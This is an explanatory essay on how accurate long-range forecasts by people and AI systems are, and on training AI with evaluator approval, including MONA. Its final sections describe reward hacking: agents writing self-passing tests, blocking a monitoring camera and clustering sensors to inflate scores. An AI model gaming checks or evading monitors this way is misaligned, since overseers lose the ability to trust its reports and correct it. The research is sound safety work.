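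Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also found that longer-range forecasts were more accurate among 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts. The average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, although only 1,369 forecasts were in the second group. On Metaculus, longer-range forecasts were less accurate, with a score of 0.151 within a year and about 0.17 beyond it.

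People choose which questions to ask, and the long-range ones are often easier, so PredictionBook's results don't show that its users are better at predicting the distant future than the near future. A 20-year question about whether France will still exist gets good forecasts from the start, while a one-week question about a close vote may get poor ones until the last day. PredictionBook users gave more extreme probabilities on longer questions, which fits this explanation. On both sites, events happened less often than users had forecast, and this bias grew with the horizon. If the same bias affects plans, evaluators will expect too many of a plan's distant milestones to be reached on time.

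Such data cannot establish when forecasts become no better than guessing, because the estimate depends on the choice of curve. When niplav fitted one plausible curve to the PredictionBook forecasts, the estimate was about 18 years. With another curve, it was less than a day.

### Forecasts up to a year ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project ran a large forecasting tournament in which most forecasts looked one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, published a graph from the project showing how well participants could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't, at different times before a question closed. About 375 days before closing, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance. *Superforecasters*, the participants with the best records, did much better than chance at that point, and about as well as they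 did 125 days before closing. Just before closing, both groups were nearly always on the right side of 50%.

The flat stretch between 375 and 125 days is encouraging, and Open Philanthropy considers it compatible with a fairly slow decline in accuracy beyond a year. But the graph includes no forecasts made much more than a year ahead. The superforecasters were also a selected group, so their results may be a poor guide to how well an ordinary city official can forecast.

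### Judgments over 5, 10 and 25 years

In 2015, Tetlock and a co-author wrote that nobody had shown an ability to predict politics or economics ten years out beyond "the excruciatingly obvious". In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. Some participants specialised in the topic, and the rest were highly educated generalists.

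The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" row scores a forecaster who gives every candidate event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known that share in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
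| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Errors more than doubled between 5 and 25 years in every group. Some of that increase came from a larger uncertainty term rather than a loss of skill, because more events happen in 25 years than in 5. Comparing forecasters' errors with the base rate's partly corrects for this. On borders, forecasters' errors were about a third smaller than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth smaller at 25, so they had lost most of their skill. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error at 25 years was still half that of the base rate.

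Specialists made better forecasts about nuclear weapons than generalists did at every horizon. They assigned an average probability of 72% to the events that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists assigned 52% and 13%. Specialists were also wrong less often when they put the chance above 50%, 23% of the time compared with 45% for generalists. Expertise made no detectable difference to forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political science has no comparably firm principles for predicting when borders change. If that is right, the officials might foresee the decay of an undrained street on clay fairly well, but not whether a future council will keep funding the plan.

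This is limited evidence for a general conclusion. The nuclear result depends on three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance of success, and they warn against sweeping conclusions. The poor conditions may also have hidden skill, since participants spent about a minute on each country and could not give a probability between 0 and 10%.

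More recent comparisons of specialists and generalists are also mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts made by 169 participants in 2022 on 38 questions that had been answered by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that experts predicted AI progress over 18 months better than superforecasters did, though both groups expected slower progress than occurred.

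The 25-year study also found that people tend to underestimate how risk builds up over time, which matters for slow or rare harms. If a street has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of collapsing within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Forecasters who gave at least 10% for the first five years mostly gave lower figures for later periods than this formula implies. An official who does the same will underestimate the danger of leaving the drains for another decade.

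The other finding is that a good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to catastrophes. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had come in those years, they would have scored worse, 0.85 to 0.73 (lower is better).

### Why older forecasts teach so little

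Open Philanthropy tried to check the accuracy of published forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, but learned little. Many were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 doesn't specify how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the two available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

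Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. There was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with, such as extending the existing trend, and a high success rate may only mean that they picked easy questions. Few had much reason to be accurate, because hardly anyone had planned to check. When one method did better than another, the studies were seldom designed to show why. Open Philanthropy was also unsure how far the results would apply to the forecasts it makes for grants, which it writes quickly and often imprecisely.

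These problems explain why we know little about how accurate long-range forecasts are, but they don't show that such forecasts fail. When a city approves a plan, it could avoid most of these problems by recording the probability that each street will meet a stated standard in year seven, along with a simple extrapolation for comparison, though it would still have to wait seven years for the first score.

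### AI and human forecasters in 2026

AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on the usual kinds of question. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

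ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar result. The institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The superforecasters had last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate their performance to newer questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute also grants that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus result doesn't have this weakness, because the professionals answered the current questions.

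Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market's price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. Humans and AIs may perform equally well on these questions partly because both can stay close to the market price, which is already a good estimate.

All of this concerns fairly short horizons. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is designed to measure longer ones eventually, as each question based on a data series requires eight forecasts, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. But only a fraction of the questions have answers so far, and those are mostly the shortest-range ones, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The test began in 2024, so its first three-year forecasts come due in 2027 and its first ten-year forecasts in 2034,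 by which time developers will have repeatedly replaced the systems that made them.

It is hard to avoid the wait by testing models on old questions, because a current model asked in 2026 to forecast 2025 from the viewpoint of 2015 has already read what happened. The Metaculus review *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the answers. A developer could train a model only on text written before 2016 and test it on the following decade. This test would be informative, but the model would have less text to learn from than current models do, and a few later documents in its training data could spoil the results.

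Nobody knows how accurately today's AI systems can forecast ten years ahead, or whether they can do it better than people. Their short-range results make it likely that they can weigh evidence and use base rates as well as a skilled person. This skill should help at any horizon, but it can't supply information that doesn't exist yet. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) also considers it unresolved how AI accuracy declines on less conventional questions.

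### What inaccurate forecasts cost when choosing a plan

Officials can benefit from forecasts that are often wrong, as long as better plans tend to get better forecasts. Suppose the AI system offers 100 road plans, and the officials choose the one with the best forecast. Let r be the correlation between the forecasts and the plans' true values, so that r = 1 is perfect foresight and r = 0 is no better than guessing. We measure value in standard deviations (SD) from the average plan.

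If forecasts and true values are normally distributed, the highest of 100 independent forecasts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations (SD) above the mean forecast. Choosing the plan with that forecast gives an expected gain of about 2.5r SD in true value over picking a plan at random, where r is the correlation between forecasts and true values. The gain is 2.5r rather than 2.5 because part of a high forecast is error.

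| r | True value of the chosen plan | Forecast for the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 8.4 |

If one SD is worth $10 million to the city, a fall in r from 0.9 to 0.3 reduces the expected gain from about $23 million to $7.5 million. The weaker forecast is still well worth having, but considering more plans does little to make up for the lost accuracy. With r = 0.3, choosing the best-looking of 1,000 plans gains only about 0.97 SD, while an evaluator with r = 0.9 would gain about 0.76 SD by choosing from just three.

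The last column shows how much the forecast for the chosen plan overstates the plan's value, assuming each forecast equals the true value plus an independent random error. As with the 1,000 equally good plans in the previous section, a plan is more likely to rank first if its error raises its forecast. At r = 0.3, the chosen plan is forecast to be 8.4 SD better than average but is 0.75 SD better. A city that compared this forecast with the plan's price could badly overpay.

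The correction is to multiply each forecast's distance from the average by r². At r = 0.3, this turns 8.4 into about 0.75. The correction can change the ranking only if some forecasts are more accurate than others. Suppose a familiar plan is forecast to be 2 above average with r = 0.9, and an unfamiliar one 4 above average with r = 0.3. The corrected values are 1.62 and 0.36, so the familiar plan is better. The officials need to know r to make this correction, and for ten-year forecasts they usually won't.

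A plan's total value also includes early effects, which people can forecast better. Suppose r is 0.9 for early effects and 0.3 for late ones, early and late effects are unrelated, and late effects account for 90% of the variance in value between plans. An evaluator choosing from 100 plans gains about 0.71 SD by considering only early effects, and about 1.01 SD by combining both forecasts, each properly corrected. Adding even a poor forecast of late effects can therefore considerably improve a reward that leaves them out.

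This arithmetic assumes that the AI system isn't exploiting errors in the officials' forecasts. If it fills its list with plans that look cheap only because the officials overlook drainage, r among those plans could be close to zero or even negative. If r is negative, the best-looking plan will on average be worse than one picked at random. The arithmetic also assumes a normal distribution, which fits poorly where a few plans carry a small risk of disaster.

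The values of r here are illustrative. None of the studies above measured how well forecasts rank competing plans, and their scores for yes-or-no events don't convert directly into r. The officials also need a different kind of forecast, since they have to predict both the future condition of the roads and how much difference a plan will make to it.

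## How well people and AI systems predict what policies, projects and research plans will do

An official can forecast the condition of the roads correctly and still misjudge the road plan. Suppose a city plans to postpone drainage work, and 30% of its outer streets will fail by year seven if it does. Without the postponement, 26% would fail anyway because the clay beneath them is shifting. An official who expects 30% with the plan and 10% without it will be right about how many streets fail under the plan, but will think that postponing the work ruins 20% of the streets when it ruins only 4%.

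The effect of an action is the difference between what happens after it and what would have happened otherwise (the *counterfactual*). The city follows only one plan, so nobody observes the counterfactual, and the official's mistake could go unnoticed even in year seven. Forecasting two futures can also add error. If each forecast has an independent error of about 5 percentage points, the difference between them has an error of about 7, which is larger than the effect in this example. Errors that affect both forecasts equally, such as expecting too mild a winter, cancel out.

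Researchers can estimate the counterfactual with a *randomised controlled trial*, in which a lottery decides which people or villages receive a programme. If the groups are large enough, they differ on average only in whether they received the programme, so the difference in their results estimates its effect. Someone who predicts a trial's result is therefore predicting the programme's effect, and researchers can score the prediction against the result.

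### Predicting the results of trials

The economist David Rhys Bernard wanted to test forecasts of long-run treatment effects without waiting years for the results. He explains in Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* that he chose seven trials that were already under way and would soon have results from 5 to 10 years after they started. Forecasters could know only the early results, typically from year two, so predicting year-ten results meant forecasting eight years ahead, even though those results were due within months.

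Bernard and Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people. Experienced forecasters and academics were both more accurate than lay people, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. All three groups were overconfident, but the experienced forecasters were less so. This helps explain why they beat the academics when the score covered the whole range of effects they thought likely, even though their best single guesses were no better than the academics'. Some randomly chosen participants also received forecasting advice, details of the programme or facts about the place, but none of this detectably improved their accuracy. This is discouraging for officials, who naturally ask for more detail when a plan is difficult.

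Forecasters can pick the better of two policies without accurately estimating the effect of either. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis compared forecasts by 863 people, mainly economists, with the results of seven trials. In a Swedish trial, a payment of about $24 raised COVID-19 vaccination by about 4 percentage points, and information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7. While 55% of individual experts expected the payment to work better, the average forecast from a group of ten experts ranked it higher 95% of the time.

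Across 161 pairs of policies, individuals picked the better one 65% of the time, groups of ten 82% and groups of thirty 86%. Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel out. It can't correct a mistake that most experts share, and Otis notes that larger groups would then pick the wrong answer more consistently. The pairs also overlap, so they provide less evidence than 161 independent pairs would. Several of the trials tested short nudges rather than programmes meant to work for years.

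In *Predicting experimental results*, DellaVigna and Pope compared 18 ways of motivating people to work at an online task. The correlation between forecasts and true values, r, was 0.77 for the average forecast of 208 experts. This average was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. The correlation is high, but the task was simple and the results were immediate.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers a much wider range of research, with results from 66 projects. The average forecast was again quite informative, although forecasters tended to overestimate effects. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. An evaluator may therefore do better by averaging everyone's forecasts than by trusting the most confident specialist.

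### How uncertainty about effects grows over 20 years

An analysis by Rethink Priorities estimates how quickly forecasts of effects become less accurate as the time horizon lengthens. Instead of human judgments, it uses a statistical method that predicts a trial's later results from its early ones. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) tested this method on long-run development trials. The analysis covers eight trials of programmes such as cash grants and deworming, with horizons of 1 to 20 years.

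The predictions underestimated benefits by 0.047 standard deviations on average. After correction for this bias, the squared error on a given question grew by about 0.0009 a year (95% confidence interval −0.0013 to 0.0031), so the data are compatible with no growth.

To see what this means for a decision, let σ² be the variance of true effects between programmes and k the yearly growth in squared error. Someone who starts out expecting no effect should multiply a forecast t years ahead by

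w(t) = σ² / (σ² + k·t)

With σ² = 0.054 and k = 0.0009, w is 0.86 at ten years. With k = 0.0058, the highest rate in the analysis, w is 0.48. In the previous section's notation, w is r², so r would be about 0.93 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

The officials will probably not do this well, because the statistical method used results from the programme's first years, whereas the officials rate their plan before anyone has laid any asphalt. The formula also assumes that forecasts have no error at a horizon of zero, and the correction for bias required knowing the final results. Trials with a long follow-up may be the ones whose early results looked strong, which could make their later results easier to predict. The analysis has no data beyond 20 years. Its preferred estimate is that w falls to 10% after 561 years, but other assumptions about the shape of the curve give figures from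 68 to 13,276 years.

### Official appraisals and what happened afterwards

Governments routinely predict the effects of rules and projects before approving them, and researchers have sometimes checked those predictions afterwards. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted costs of 28 environmental and workplace safety rules with later assessments. The prediction of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. For American federal rules, the predicted cost per unit, such as per tonne of pollution removed, was often accurate, and it was too low about as often as it was too high. Much of the error in total cost came from misjudging how much effect a rule would have. If a rule cost less because it removed less pollution than expected, its benefits were probably smaller too.

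Cost forecasts for large construction projects tend to be too low. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) examined 258 transport projects and found that almost nine in ten cost more than forecast. On average, costs exceeded forecasts by 28% across all projects, 45% for rail and 20% for roads. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Honest mistakes should be too high about as often as too low, and should shrink with experience, so the paper concluded that promoters deliberately underestimate costs to get their projects approved.

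Selection could explain part of the pattern even if nobody is dishonest. A project is more likely to win approval if its cost forecast happens to be too low, as with the best-looking of 100 road plans. If a city's past roads cost 20% more than forecast on average, officials can add 20% to the next forecast without knowing why the forecasts are too low. They can make this correction because the city's accounts show what each road cost, but it would be much harder to tell from the accounts whether a road was worth building.

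### What happened to rated research ideas when experts carried them out

Research plans provide a cleaner test, because experts can rate the same plan before and after someone carries it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran such a test in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas for getting better results from language models, mostly through new ways of prompting. Experts had written some of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others. In an earlier study, expert reviewers who didn't know which were which had rated the AI ideas higher.

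Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic they preferred. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. 58 expert reviewers then rated the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

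| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score of the human ideas fell by 0.63 points, while their other scores barely changed. The AI ideas fell by 1.05 points for novelty, 1.76 for excitement, 1.88 for effectiveness and 1.98 overall. The difference between the two groups' changes was statistically significant on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up slightly behind, but when each idea's scores were averaged, the final difference between the groups was not significant on any measure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

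Changes made to the ideas while they were being carried out explain little of the gap. Six AI ideas had called for people to judge the results, and the researchers used automatic checks instead to save time and money. When those six ideas are excluded, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that the method would work and rated how interesting that would be. One wrote that a paper's worth was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Afterwards, they could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative or needed a lot of computation. They also noticed flaws, such as missing comparisons, that they could in principle have found in the proposal. Stricter reviewing alone can't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further, because the human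 ideas went through the same process.

The weak correlation between early and late scores is a bigger problem than the average fall for an evaluator who has to choose among ideas. For the AI ideas, early and late excitement were moderately negatively correlated, so choosing the most exciting proposals would have done worse than choosing at random, though with 24 ideas that could be chance. Current models probably have better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but the people who misjudged its ideas were experts, and human reviewers have not improved as models have.

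Some benchmarks for research judgment would not detect such mistakes. Anthropic's TASTE, for example, tests whether a model agrees with safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better, so a model that made the same mistakes as the researchers could still score perfectly.

### AI predictions of research results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well experts and a language model could predict which of two methods, such as two ways of bypassing a model's safeguards, would do better on a set of benchmarks. The forecasters were given descriptions of both methods. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past comparisons and let it look up earlier papers. It was right on 29 pairs (64.4%),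 but with so few pairs, the size of its lead is uncertain.

The AI system's skill came mostly from training on past results. It scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs, but GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did little or no better than chance without that training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result. A small model trained on past comparisons scored 77.1%, while the much larger GPT-5 scored 61.1% without that training.

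Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas that experts had carried out, half of them generated by AI. It got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time.

By October 2026, the strongest models could make useful predictions without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine learning programs and ran the changed programs. Five models then predicted how much each change would alter the program's score. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49, or r = 0.7). The researchers estimated that picking the idea it ranks highest would bring about 70% of the gain from picking the best. Its accuracy varied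 widely by task, with R² ranging from 0.94 for classifying toxic comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. The researchers had asked for half the changes to make the score worse, so telling good changes from bad may have been easier than it would be among ideas that all aim to help.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. A cautious forecaster should underestimate them too, because nobody can foresee all of the variation. Bansal and colleagues' figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one unit, the actual improvement averages about 0.8. Someone who uses its forecasts to choose ideas should therefore shrink them a little rather than enlarge them.

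### TasteVal

Researchers rarely have to predict everything in advance, because they can run an experiment, look at the result and choose the next one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems do this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The system being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries out the experiments. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared the AI systems with the best human attempt at each task.

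The *compute multiplier* measures efficiency. A system that reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On these tasks, AI systems now choose experiments more efficiently than strong human researchers do.

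Scoring an attempt typically took less than ten minutes, and the result depends partly on this quick feedback. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores from the models and did not tell them how the scores would be calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts used for comparison had been able to see their scores.

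In a separate test of prediction alone, models read a description of an experiment and earlier results from the same project, then predicted the experiment's score. The best model closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the lowest error that random variation allows. So the models' efficiency comes from learning quickly as well as from foresight, and a planner with only one attempt can't benefit from learning quickly.

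### What makes foresight better or worse

Similar past cases seem to help most. Models that had been guessing made useful forecasts after training on thousands of earlier comparisons, and data on past overruns improve a cost forecast even if nobody understands what caused them. The officials could look for cities with clay soil that postponed their drainage work. They would still need to ask how those cities would have fared without the delay, since a city may postpone drainage because it is already short of money.

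Early results help when they already show the difference that matters. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models predicted which of two training runs would end with the better result. When the difference was visible early, every model that compared the runs directly ordered them correctly, but simply assuming that the current leader would stay ahead gave the same order. Pairs that differed later or less visibly were harder. The road plan is hard in the same way, because postponing the drains makes the first years look better.

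Past cases become less useful for prediction as conditions change. A drain works much as it did 20 years ago, for example, but rainfall, traffic and council budgets may have changed. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo, whose knowledge ended in 2021, the same training they gave GPT-4.1, and its accuracy rose only from 45% to 53.7%. They suspect outdated knowledge was part of the reason, though GPT-3.5-turbo was also a weaker model.

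Evaluators also do worse if they gain from optimism or are attached to the idea. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, people expected too much of a programme even after learning that a pilot had found no effect, and those who called themselves experts in the area were especially slow to change their minds. Railway promoters also have money and careers at stake. AI systems may be less prone to this bias. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models rated their own ideas more favourably than other models did, although the experiment did not reward them for doing so.

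Training data is also easier to collect for research forecasts than for forecasts about ten-year plans. Most such research ideas produce a result within hours, weeks or a few months, so Wen and colleagues could collect 6,000 comparisons to train on. To learn about road plans in the same way, a developer would need thousands of finished ten-year plans, and even the newest would be a decade old.

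## Rewarding the plan instead of its results

A developer who can't collect thousands of finished ten-year plans can use the officials' forecast as the reward. Researchers call this *approval*, a reward that an evaluator gives by predicting how useful an action will be, without observing its results. The officials' rating of the road plan is an example, as are most ratings in RLHF. Some researchers propose to keep using approval when an AI system acts over many steps, where developers would normally reward the results achieved by the end of the episode.

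### Approval-directed agents

Christiano proposed the idea in 2014. He imagined a person, Hugh, overseeing an AI system, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In chess, Arthur would choose the moves Hugh thinks are good, even where a stronger player would choose better ones. The weaker of the two limits how good the decisions can be, because an action has to look good to both.

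In exchange, Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh, the human overseer, rates actions carelessly, Arthur, the AI, will do half-hearted work, and Hugh will probably notice. A system that pursues a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because people would correct it. Arthur has a reason to hide an error only if Hugh would approve of hiding it.

The ratings must still reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur believes that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under a car and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh would instead give −1,000 to crossing a bridge that collapses, the expected rating of crossing falls to about −9, and Arthur takes the detour. Officials who only mark which of two road plans they prefer would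 also fail to show how bad a rare disaster would be.

The research organisation Ought later made a related case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. It favoured supervising reasoning steps that people can understand, partly because this lets developers apply machine learning where no outcome is available, as in long-range forecasting and policy decisions. According to *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, the writer Holden Karnofsky took up the same idea, drawing mainly on Christiano, and it is now also called MONA.

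### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, turned approval into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training strengthens each step only for that step's own reward, which makes the optimisation short-sighted, but the evaluator considers the future when giving approval.

Let s be the situation at a given step, a the action, and r(s, a) the immediate reward. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximises

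r(s, a) + expected value of (γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … until the end of the episode)

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. MONA looks for the action that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

The formulas for ordinary training and MONA both have a term for the future. In ordinary training, that term comes from rewards the system later receives, so the system has a reason to do anything that raises them, including interfering with how people measure its work. In MONA, the term comes from the evaluator's opinion at the time of the step, and later rewards don't affect how training treats that step.

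Suppose an AI system now runs the city's road maintenance. In year one, it decides where to put sensors that measure wear. In year two, it spends the repair budget and is rewarded for the road condition the sensors measure. The officials prefer sensors across the whole city, so they rate that choice 6 and a cluster in the centre 5. They don't suspect that clustered sensors would let the system repair only the centre and still get an excellent score.

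| Sensors | Rating in year one | Best score in year two | Total in ordinary training (γ = 1) | Value of the year-one step in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 6 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Clustered | 5 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

Ordinary training favours clustering the sensors, while MONA favours spreading them out. The officials didn't have to recognise the trick for MONA to avoid it, but they did have to rate its first step, clustering the sensors, no higher than spreading them out. If they had rated clustering higher, perhaps because it was cheaper to install, MONA would have favoured it too.

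*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call it *multi-step* when it requires at least two steps and no single step is enough, as with the sensors and the repairs. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking, but not the incentive to mislead the evaluator into approving a single step. It therefore offers no extra protection when a system delivers a whole ten-year plan in one answer.

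### An agent that writes its own tests

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solve short programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. The first model then wrote the program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. The set-up represents future work in which people have to rely partly on an AI system to define success.

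Suppose the task is to recognise prime numbers. An agent could write tests for 4, 6, 8 and 9, for which the correct answer is "no". A program that always answers "no" would pass every test.

Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct tests that all had the same output, followed by programs that did little more than return that output. The agent earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests not used in training. The agent trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did much better on the thorough tests. Both agents received the same scores for the same work. The only difference was that ordinary training also credited the test-writing step with the reward for the program that followed.

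Farquhar and colleagues repeated each kind of training ten times and confirmed that the MONA agent had also tried the trick during training without adopting it. The problem was somewhat artificial, because Gemini was already good at such tasks and they had to tell it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

### An agent that can block a camera

The other experiment uses a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both in. The intended solution would score 0.90 if it took 10 steps, while the trick would score 1.75 if it took 25.

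Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how valuable each situation would be to an agent that behaves as intended. With this approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and stopped, but with a long enough horizon it blocked the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original project's published data for a version that trained a neural network. After ordinary training, the agent used the trick 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. After training with MONA, it used the trick 0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

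Farquhar and colleagues also tried intermediate horizons, at which the agent counts the real rewards of the next few steps and relies on approval after that, and they added random errors to the approval. With accurate approval, one step was enough. The noisier the approval, the longer the horizon the agent needed to complete the task at all, because a few steps of real reward can make up for some of the errors. A longer horizon also made the agent more likely to use the trick. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did the job well and left the camera alone over a range of horizons.

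This is encouraging for evaluators who make random mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about evaluators who share a systematic mistake, such as officials who all overlook drainage. The approval also came from a calculation that had the right behaviour built in, so the experiment shows what training can do with good foresight, but not whether people have that foresight.

Heath replaced the calculated approval with approval from two simple models, trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to the trick. The best agent never used the trick, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so we can't tell yet whether learned approval is safe or just too weak to teach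 the agent anything.

### Where the approval comes from

An evaluator can arrive at approval in several ways. Farquhar and colleagues describe six, roughly from the safest to the least safe. For one step of the road work, they would look like this:

1. The officials predict how they would carry on after the step themselves, and approve it if it would help them. This rules out any step they wouldn't know how to follow up.
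2. The officials predict how useful the step will be if the AI system carries on, without seeing what it does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they could not have made.
3. The officials ask a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. The predictor may foresee that a trick will score well and report a high value without mentioning the trick.
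4. The officials carry on from the step themselves, in a realistic simulator or in the real city, and base their approval on the result. The system can then gain by nudging them into completing a trick without realising it.
5. The officials let the AI system carry on in a simulator and judge what happens. This is close to ordinary training, except that the system can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out.
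6. The officials let the system finish the work in the real city and calculate the approval from the real result, which amounts to ordinary training.

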